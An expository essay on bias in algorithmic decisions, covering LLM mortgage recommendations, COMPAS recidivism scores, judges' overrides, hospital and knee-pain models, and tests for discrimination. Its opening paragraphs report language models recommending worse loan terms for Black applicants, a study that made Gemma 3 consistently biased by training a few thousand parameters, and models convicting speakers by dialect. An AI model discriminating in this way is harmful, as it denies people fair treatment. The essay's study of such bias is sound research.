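Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real mortgage applications. They made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns across eight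 models from three companies, and when only an applicant's name suggested their race.

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. This fix is easier than any available for thin files, because the model only had to ignore a fact it should not have used. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) also found racial differences when language models assessed simulated mortgage applicants, larger than those historically seen in lending.

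*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no such gap in Google's Gemma 3, a model whose inner workings researchers can inspect. The model treated both versions equally in 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. But the numbers it computed before answering differed between the two versions, and the difference grew through most of its layers.

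Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether this hidden difference affected the model's decisions by multiplying it by up to 40 and adding it to the model's calculations partway through. At some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Pushing applications towards one racial group changed many decisions, while pushing them towards the other changed few. Gemma 3 and another model, Qwen 2.5, differed in which direction changed more decisions.

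Such large interventions do not happen in ordinary use, so they do not show that the model treats real applicants unfairly, but they do suggest that its fairness is fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters. They also note that lenders do not normally use language models alone to assess credit risk, because conventional models usually predict better from tables of figures. Lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from documents for another model to score, which could carry a bias into the result less visibly.

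### Discrimination law

American law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. A score that does not use race rarely counts as disparate treatment, so disparate impact has been the main legal ground for challenging such scores. The official commentary on Regulation B used to say that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged on that ground.

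The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now issues the regulation, removed that warning in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The bureau argues that the Act's text does not mention the effects of a lender's actions, and that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when designing policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, and many critics said that disparate-impact claims become more important as lenders adopt AI. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

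The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. It generally does not cover unsecured personal loans like those Coots and colleagues studied. On the CFPB's reading, women overcharged because of a gender-blind score would have little basis for a federal claim unless the lender intended to discriminate.

The courts may not accept that reading. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the bureau on October 29. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Meanwhile, New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues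 to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that mortgage lenders are challenging it in federal court, saying it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions. This conflict is hard to avoid because, as Coots and colleagues' results show, a lender may be unable to correct a score's errors about a group without taking account of who belongs to it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine the training data for bias and to make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In a 2023 data-protection case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on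 it. This can give applicants the right to have a person review the result.

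## Outcomes that officials help to produce: recidivism prediction

Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers usually check the predictions against court records, which show a new crime only if someone reports or notices it and the police make an arrest. What counts as a correct prediction therefore depends partly on the police, whereas a lender's records show a missed payment no matter who works at the bank.

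Recidivism models are meant to predict reoffending, but their label is usually re-arrest or reconviction within a fixed period. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant). According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the company's guide describes the score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years", but when the company tested the score in 2009, it counted arrests that led to a charge. Many crimes never lead to a charge. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics in which police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

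### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose courts release 100 defendants from Riverside and 100 from Hillside, and 40 from each neighbourhood commit a new crime within two years. Police patrol Riverside more heavily, so they catch half of its reoffenders but only a quarter of Hillside's.

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| People the police re-arrest | 20 | 10 |
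| Reoffenders whom the records show as law-abiding | 20 | 30 |
| Risk according to an accurate model of re-arrest | 20% | 10% |

The model rates people from Riverside as twice as risky as others, although they are no more likely to reoffend. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. The bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe would not correct them either, because a re-arrest label records everyone the police did not catch as not having reoffended.

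Deleting the defendant's address would not solve the problem. If residents of both neighbourhoods had each committed four crimes, the police would have caught the typical Riverside resident for two and the typical Hillside resident for one. A model that counts past arrests would still rate Riverside residents as riskier, and its predictions of re-arrest would still be accurate.

Extra information can make a model worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a simple and a complex model in a simulation where the true behaviour is known. The complex model always predicted arrest better, but under some conditions the simple one predicted behaviour better. A developer who judged them by how well they predicted re-arrest would always pick the complex one.

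### Human ratings among the inputs

People also influence the facts that go into a score. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes 137 COMPAS questions put to defendants after arrest, including whether their parents have ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The company equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. ProPublica reported that the formula includes education and employment, but the company kept the exact calculation secret.

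Other tools rely on ratings more openly. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) scores defendants on matters such as substance use, where a score of 3 can mean a serious drinking problem that interferes with work, and someone has to decide what counts as serious. A tool's design can also rest on judgment. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, write that COMPAS is not a machine-learning tool and seems to be driven largely by human judgments. Calling it an outcome-trained model would therefore be misleading, though its users judge it by outcomes.

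### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what happened to the defendants over the next two years. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone above 4, which the company labels medium or high risk, as rated risky. The main results covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
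|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| Rated risky, among those with no re-arrest (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those with a re-arrest (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrest rate among those rated risky | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated risky. COMPAS also more often underestimated the risk of white defendants who were later arrested again.

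The developer, equivant, replied that ProPublica had ignored the different rates of recidivism in the two groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* defends the tool by *predictive parity*, which requires a risky rating to mean the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS roughly meets this standard, as the last row shows, though among defendants rated risky, a slightly larger share of Black defendants than white defendants had a new arrest.

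ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way the reporters assembled their two-year sample inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the share of defendants rated risky who reoffended, but it hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still held.

### Why both sides could be right

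Chouldechova proved that a tool cannot generally satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded rates differ. Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's re-arrest rate, and PPV is the share of people rated risky who have a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p is higher for one, that group must have a higher FPR.

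A hypothetical tool rates two groups of 100 people, of whom 50 are re-arrested in the first group and 30 in the second. In both groups, it rates 60% of the people who are re-arrested as risky, and 60% of its risky ratings prove correct. In the first group, it rates 50 people risky and is wrong about 20 of them, who make up 40% of the 50 people with no re-arrest. In the second, it rates 30 people risky and is wrong about 12, or 17% of the 70 with no re-arrest. The tool is equally accurate in both groups by the first two measures, but people who are not re-arrested are more than twice as likely to be rated risky if they belong to the first group. All three rates could be equal across the groups only if the re-arrest rates were equal or the predictions were perfect.

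Compromises are possible, but they have drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates in Broward County while keeping predictive parity would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up exact predictive parity, for example by using different cut-offs for different groups.

Tools sometimes fail to meet the developer's preferred standard, too. Ludwig and Mullainathan show that in Kentucky, the same score on the Public Safety Assessment, another widely used tool, corresponded to different crime rates for Black and white defendants. The difference favoured white defendants at some scores and Black defendants at others.

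### What both standards take for granted

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute treated re-arrest as the true measure of reoffending. In Riverside and Hillside, a perfect tool would give a risky rating to all 40 future reoffenders in each neighbourhood and to nobody else. A researcher with only arrest records would find that 50% of its risky ratings were correct in Riverside, but only 25% in Hillside. The false positive rate would seem to be 25% in Riverside (20 of the 80 people with no re-arrest) and 33% in Hillside (30 of 90). The perfect tool would fail both tests and look biased against Hillside, where the police catch fewer reoffenders.

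By contrast, the model that rated Riverside as twice as risky would do well by the developer's standard, because its risk estimates of 20% and 10% match the arrest records exactly. Like an essay engine tested against biased raters, it scores well by reproducing the fault in the label. Chouldechova acknowledges that findings about fairness may mislead if police catch offenders from some groups more often than others.

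### COMPAS against untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online, and each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants and predicted who would reoffend. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that people were right 63% of the time and COMPAS 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

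The participants also made mistakes much like the tool's. For both, the false positive rate was close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white ones, even though these participants had not seen the defendants' race. They had seen criminal records, which can carry a racial difference into a prediction by a person or a program.

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, looked at whether people and COMPAS were right about the same defendants. They combined the answers of the 20 people who had judged each defendant. The combined answer and COMPAS disagreed about 32% of defendants, and both were wrong about another 19%. Merging the two barely improved predictions, because both relied heavily on age and prior record and so failed when those facts were uninformative.

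Later work was more favorable to the tools. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* points out that COMPAS was more accurate than individual participants, who matched it only when the answers of 20 were pooled. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a similar result, then changed the conditions that had made the task easy. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, but judges rarely get feedback so quickly. When participants predicted violent re-arrest without this feedback, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. With feedback, they were right 83% of the time.

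Predicting that none of those defendants would have a violent re-arrest is also right 89% of the time, because only 11% had one. Ranking defendants by risk is a fairer test. For one set of LSI-R cases, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts about each defendant, including employment and substance use. The half of defendants whom people considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison or jail, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by a statistical model trained on the same facts participants saw contained 80%. Unlike the model, people made little use of the extra facts.

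Professional judges may not do much better than these volunteers. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which New Jersey judges predicted the recidivism of 960 defendants in the 1970s. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. But all these comparisons judge predictions against official records, which favors a model that has learned whom the police tend to arrest over a person who considers only who will commit a crime.

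### How far arrests misrepresent crime

The distortion depends on the offence. Police find most drug and traffic offences by looking for them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for such crimes. A general recidivism score like the one ProPublica studied counts many minor offences as well as serious ones.

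Some researchers therefore prefer to test tools on arrests for violence. Victims often report violent crimes, and officers have less choice about whether to make an arrest. The racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims describe them in surveys, also roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that these arrests could measure who commits violent crimes with almost no racial bias.

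Fogliato and colleagues checked this against police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, or that communities with a history of heavy policing may cooperate less.

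If these figures are right, a model trained on arrests for robbery or assault could underrate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders', the opposite of the usual worry. But the records contain only crimes that police knew about. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research that found that when Black and white people committed crimes together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Their own estimates of the effect of race changed size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. Arrests for violence are probably a better label than arrests in general, but the case for treating them as neutral is weak. Arrest rates also vary so much between types of crime that a model could badly underestimate the risk from some offenders, such as sex offenders.

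Another approach is to estimate the crimes that never led to arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, using national surveys of crime victims and drug use. Risk tools showed only modest racial bias when the researchers compared people with similar arrest histories, but that comparison assumes that people with similar histories behaved similarly. If two men each have two arrests, but police catch the first for half of his crimes and the second for a quarter, the first has committed four crimes and the second eight. A tool that gave them equal scores would look fair but overrate the first man's risk. The estimates depend on the surveys being accurate, and people may not report their own drug use honestly.

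*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the bias in the COMPAS data at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. It defines bias as the gap in recorded recidivism between Black and white people who are otherwise similar, and describes biased arrests as the likely but unproven cause. The estimate could be too high if the people compared differ in ways that affect how often they offend but are missing from the data, such as poverty. The Broward County records cannot settle this because their only measure of crime is what the police recorded.

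### Judges who overrule the score

Most courts leave the final decision to a judge, who might notice when a score is wrong but also has biases. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe research which found that, among defendants whom judges were about equally likely to release, Black defendants were re-arrested less often than white defendants. This suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Excessive arrests of Black people cannot explain the result, because they would have raised their re-arrest rate.

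*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored each defendant, partly from a face-to-face interview, and recommended release or detention. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

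Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that judges would not look worse merely for being lenient. They counted how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended. They used differences in strictness between judges, as the New York bail study did, to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

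By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the program. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 2025 journal version also reports that 90% of judges did worse than the program and 10% did better.

The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the program is more secure than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance. Under other ways of estimating the missing outcomes, the first figure ranges from 87% to 98% and the second from 41% to 92%. When Angelova and colleagues counted only releases that did not require money bail, the share of judges who did worse than chance fell to 8%. Many judges may have been bad at guessing who could afford bail, as well as at predicting misconduct.

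New arrests made up most of the misconduct, so a judge who correctly allowed for uneven policing could look worse than the program. Missed court dates provide a partial check because they don't depend on where the police patrol. Judges who did badly overall also tended to do badly on missed court dates, so uneven policing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The successful 10% of judges overrode the program about as often as other judges and used the recorded facts in much the same way. When Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from those facts, the better judges outperformed it and the others did worse. Such a model would thus have improved on most judges but left out something that the best judges knew. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than others to be among the better judges.

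The program treated white and non-white defendants differently even when they had the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges produced a smaller gap than the program. The judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer by this measure, so greater concern for racial equality does not seem to explain why the less accurate judges overrode the program.

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for judges, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on a program's advice has less to fear if that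 person commits a crime. The effect may not last everywhere, since Ludwig and Mullainathan mention places where judges returned to their old patterns within a few years of adopting a tool.

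## What counts as evidence that bias was removed

To show that training removed the judges' bias, a developer has to compare the model with something the bias did not affect. Several common checks don't make this comparison, so a biased model can pass them.

### Checks that a biased model can pass

Agreement with the judges is the weakest evidence that bias was removed, because a model that copies their prejudice will also agree with them. Higher average accuracy is stronger evidence, but the improvement may come entirely from removing noise, as it did in the earlier example of judges who marked one group down by five points.

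Leaving out race and checking that scores are equally accurate for each group can also fail, as happened with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for a program that offered extra care from dedicated nurses, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in roughly the top half.

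The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

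Hiding race or sex from a model can increase bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a firm whose managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model that predicts future sales without data on sex has to treat the ratings the same way for everybody, so it underestimates women's sales. If the data include sex, the model can learn to rely on the ratings only for men. This works because the sales figures do not come from the managers. If the firm trained the model to predict the ratings instead, including sex would only help it reproduce the managers' prejudice.

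Equal error rates are also unreliable evidence when the label is biased. In the Riverside and Hillside example, where police caught different shares of reoffenders, a perfect tool failed the usual fairness tests.

### Comparison with a criterion the judges did not produce

The most direct test is whether the model gives the same score to people who are equally ill or equally risky. Illness or risk must be measured independently of the people whose judgments trained the model. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

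The second measure can itself be biased. It counts a chronic illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). Some of their illnesses may not have been recorded, which would make the algorithm look fairer than it was. Blood test results are harder to bias, but they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Researchers usually look for discrimination by adjusting for everything on record about each case, which reduced these gaps to 3 or 4 percentage points. But the officers' forms included reasons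 such as "furtive movements", which were related to race and did little to predict who had a weapon. Adjusting for such a reason treats it as legitimate and hides any bias that works through it. When Jung and colleagues adjusted only for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon, the gaps grew to about 15 points.

The estimate of risk is the weak point, because nobody knows what the pedestrians who weren't frisked were carrying. If officers frisked white people only when they had strong grounds for suspicion that the forms did not record, the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe would exaggerate the gap. To test how much missing information might matter, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 items about the circumstances of each stop and measured how much their estimates changed. Errors as large as those changes would still leave gaps of at least 7.5 points. The evidence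 that a gap existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was 15 points.

A simpler test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. If searches of one group find contraband less often, police may be searching that group on weaker grounds. But success rates can also differ when police use the same threshold for everyone. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. Everyone they search in group A has a 25% chance, while in group B half have a 25% chance and half have a 75% chance. Searches then succeed 25% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B, which looks like bias against A.

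In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) found that this comparison indicated discrimination against white people in a third of California's large police agencies. Their own version indicates discrimination only when officers search a group more often and those searches turn up less. It pointed consistently to discrimination against racial minorities.

### Retraining on a different label

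If a developer changes only the label, any change in the results must come from the label. The clearest example concerns knee pain. Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white Americans even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grades don't measure. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British patients in the 1950s.

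In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, tested these explanations with data on 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had rated the pain in each knee from 0 to 100 in a questionnaire. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of them to predict these ratings, then tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

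| Groups compared | Gap in pain, in points | Share of the gap that radiologists' grades account for | Share that the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The standard grades accounted for 3% to 16% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 33% to 56% (95% confidence intervals). Much of the pain that seemed to come from outside the knee therefore had visible signs on the X-ray that the standard scale doesn't measure.

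Pierson and colleagues found little sign that the network achieved this by recognising which patients were Black and predicting more pain for them. The network predicted pain better than the grades did within every racial, income and education group, and its predictions kept most of their power after adjustment for all three characteristics. It also did better than the grades at clinics whose patients were not in its training data, where it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grades.

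The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. When Pierson and colleagues removed every Black patient from the training set, the network trained on the new label still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap from X-rays as the grades did. Networks trained on five sets of the same size that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades.

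As a check on their method, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades. It accounted for 87% of the variation in them. That is close agreement with experts, but the network would presumably have missed much of what the radiologists missed.

The study has important limits. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. Its predictions account for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades, and more than half of the racial gap remains unexplained. Pierson and colleagues also simulated a rule that made knees eligible for replacement surgery if the patient was in severe pain and the X-ray looked severe. Using the network's measure instead of the grades raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. But they did not observe how surgeons decide or test whether surgery would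 help the additional patients. The study also doesn't show that the radiologists were prejudiced, since they may have applied a poor scale fairly.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the hospital data. They trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict how many chronic illnesses would flare up, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group according to the cost model and 26.7% according to the illness model. Yet the models were about equally good at finding patients who would have high costs or many flare-ups. The largest difference was that the cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending and the illness model's for 12.1%. A developer who compared only average accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered.

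Doctors who could overrule the original algorithm corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients the illness model predicted to be sickest at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. The combined label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

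Retraining a model on a different label can show that the two labels lead to different decisions, but deciding which label is right takes an argument from outside the data. For example, a model of pain should be trained on patients' own reports because patients are the best authority on their pain, and a care program should predict illness rather than spending because illness is closer to what the program is meant to address. If an examination board retrained its essay-scoring model on a second panel's marks and the results changed, it would have no comparable reason to trust the second panel over the first.

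### Matched cases

The simplest test for bias is the one Collier ran at St George's, where he entered the same applicant as a white man and as a non-white woman. It requires no data on outcomes and no agreement about who would make a good doctor, because the two applicants are identical in every respect that should count. Researchers can also run it on people. In a study described by Kleinberg and colleagues, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more calls for an interview than those with typically African American names.

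The changed feature can be dialect rather than a name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, language models had to decide whether to convict a speaker in a simulated trial. The only evidence was one statement by the speaker, in either African American English or standard American English.

A matched-pair test measures only the effect of whatever the researcher changed. In a 2020 essay included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. The hospital algorithm Obermeyer studied would have passed a test that changed only a patient's recorded race, because race was not among its inputs. The lower spending on Black patients would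 still have lowered their scores.

A test can also appear to show a bias that isn't there. A name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so an employer who reacts to a name may not be reacting to race. And when a feature is legitimately relevant to the decision, as grammatical errors are when grading an essay, a difference in scores is not necessarily a bias.

### Chance assignment of cases to judges

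To find out whether judges treat equally risky defendants alike, a researcher needs to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated this for New York City using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which the earlier bail study there also used.

Suppose that judges who release 60% of group A find that 10% of those they release miss court or commit a new offence, and that judges who release 80% find that 15% do. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 20%. That is the average risk for the whole group, including those in jail. Suppose the same calculation gives 40% for group B. The records show how many of the released defendants misbehaved, so subtraction gives the number in jail who would have done so:

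| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would misbehave if released | 20 | 40 |
| Judges release | 80 | 65 |
| Released, among those who would behave | 68 of 80 (85%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Released, among those who would misbehave | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Judges release 15 fewer people from group B than from group A. Some of that gap reflects group B's higher risk. If judges had applied group A's release rates to group B, they would have released 75 people (85% of 60 plus 60% of 40), five fewer than in group A. The other ten arise because judges treated people in the two groups differently even when they would have behaved the same way. Unequal treatment accounts for two-thirds of the gap in this example, the same share Arnold and colleagues found for white and Black defendants in New York.

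Arnold and colleagues explain in a summary of the research that their measure includes both prejudice and indirect discrimination through facts that seem neutral. Comparisons of matched cases miss this indirect discrimination. An earlier working paper by Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both racial bias and *statistical discrimination*, where a judge treats individuals according to the average risk of their group. Tests that compare only the outcomes of people whom judges released can miss statistical discrimination, because a judge who relies on accurate group averages may make no more mistakes about one group than about the other.

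The method works for algorithms too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) tested a bail algorithm whose training data did not include race. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), by the same researchers, used this approach to remove such differences from an algorithm's inputs. The algorithm's predictions became fairer, and also more accurate because the method corrected for jailed defendants' missing outcomes.

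This method depends on a court that has many judges, assigns cases almost at random, and includes some judges who release nearly everyone. If the most lenient judge releases only 70% of defendants, the researcher has to guess how the trend continues over the remaining 30 percentage points. The method also assumes the record of misconduct is accurate. If police are quicker to arrest released defendants from group B, the group's risk will look too high, and some unequal treatment will look like a reasonable response to risk.

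### Letting the model overrule people at random

An organisation that is thinking of replacing its judges with a model can take the cases where the two disagree and follow the model in a random half and the judge in the rest. Cowgill's hiring experiment, which automatically gave interviews to a random half of the applicants the model favoured, came close to this design. The design is valuable because it produces real outcomes for people the judges would have turned away, so nobody has to estimate those outcomes.

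The people who record the outcomes must be fair and must not know whether the model or a recruiter selected each applicant. If prejudiced interviewers failed applicants whom the model had selected but recruiters would have rejected, the results would wrongly seem to support the recruiters' decisions.

A more serious problem is that the trial doesn't test cases where the model and the judges agree. Suppose that recruiters reject every applicant from a certain college and that a model trained on their decisions does the same. The model could do much better than the recruiters in the trial and still have this prejudice. A model that learned from its judges is especially likely to share their blind spots. The organisation could look for these blind spots by also accepting a few randomly chosen people whom both had rejected.

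Some decisions are unsuitable for such trials. A court could not reasonably jail people at random to test a model's advice, and releasing people at random would put others at risk. Following the model in half the cases also wouldn't help with decisions such as essay marking, because there is no later outcome to check the two sets of marks against.

### Algorithms as detectors of discrimination

Most of these tests are easier to run on a program than on a person, and Kleinberg and colleagues base a legal argument on this difference. They note that even Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment shows only that employers discriminate on average, not that a particular manager rejected a particular applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court refused to treat statistics about racial disparities in death sentences as proof of discrimination in one man's case.

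When an algorithm is involved, an investigator can break the question of bias into parts. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, which scores each applicant, from the *trainer*, which produces the screener from past data. The screener follows mechanically from the trainer, so any discrimination must enter through the choices people made in building the trainer: which outcome to predict, which facts to collect, and how to train the model, including which past cases to use. Any disparity that these choices don't explain reflects differences between the groups that existed before the firm made any decision, such as unequal schooling.

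An investigator can test each choice by changing it and retraining the model, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label. If a firm says it predicts punctuality because it values punctuality most, the investigator can check this against its past promotions. The investigator can also calculate what a firm would lose, such as sales, by narrowing a hiring gap. This would help a court decide whether the firm had a good business reason for the gap.

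The argument depends on firms keeping the training data, the label and the finished model, and letting outsiders examine and experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this and warn that, without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Companies that sell algorithms to public agencies often refuse to reveal how the algorithms work, and the makers of COMPAS refused to disclose its exact formula. Some online systems retrain so often that nobody stores the version that made a given decision. Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, along with data on patients' later health, and they describe this access as unusual.

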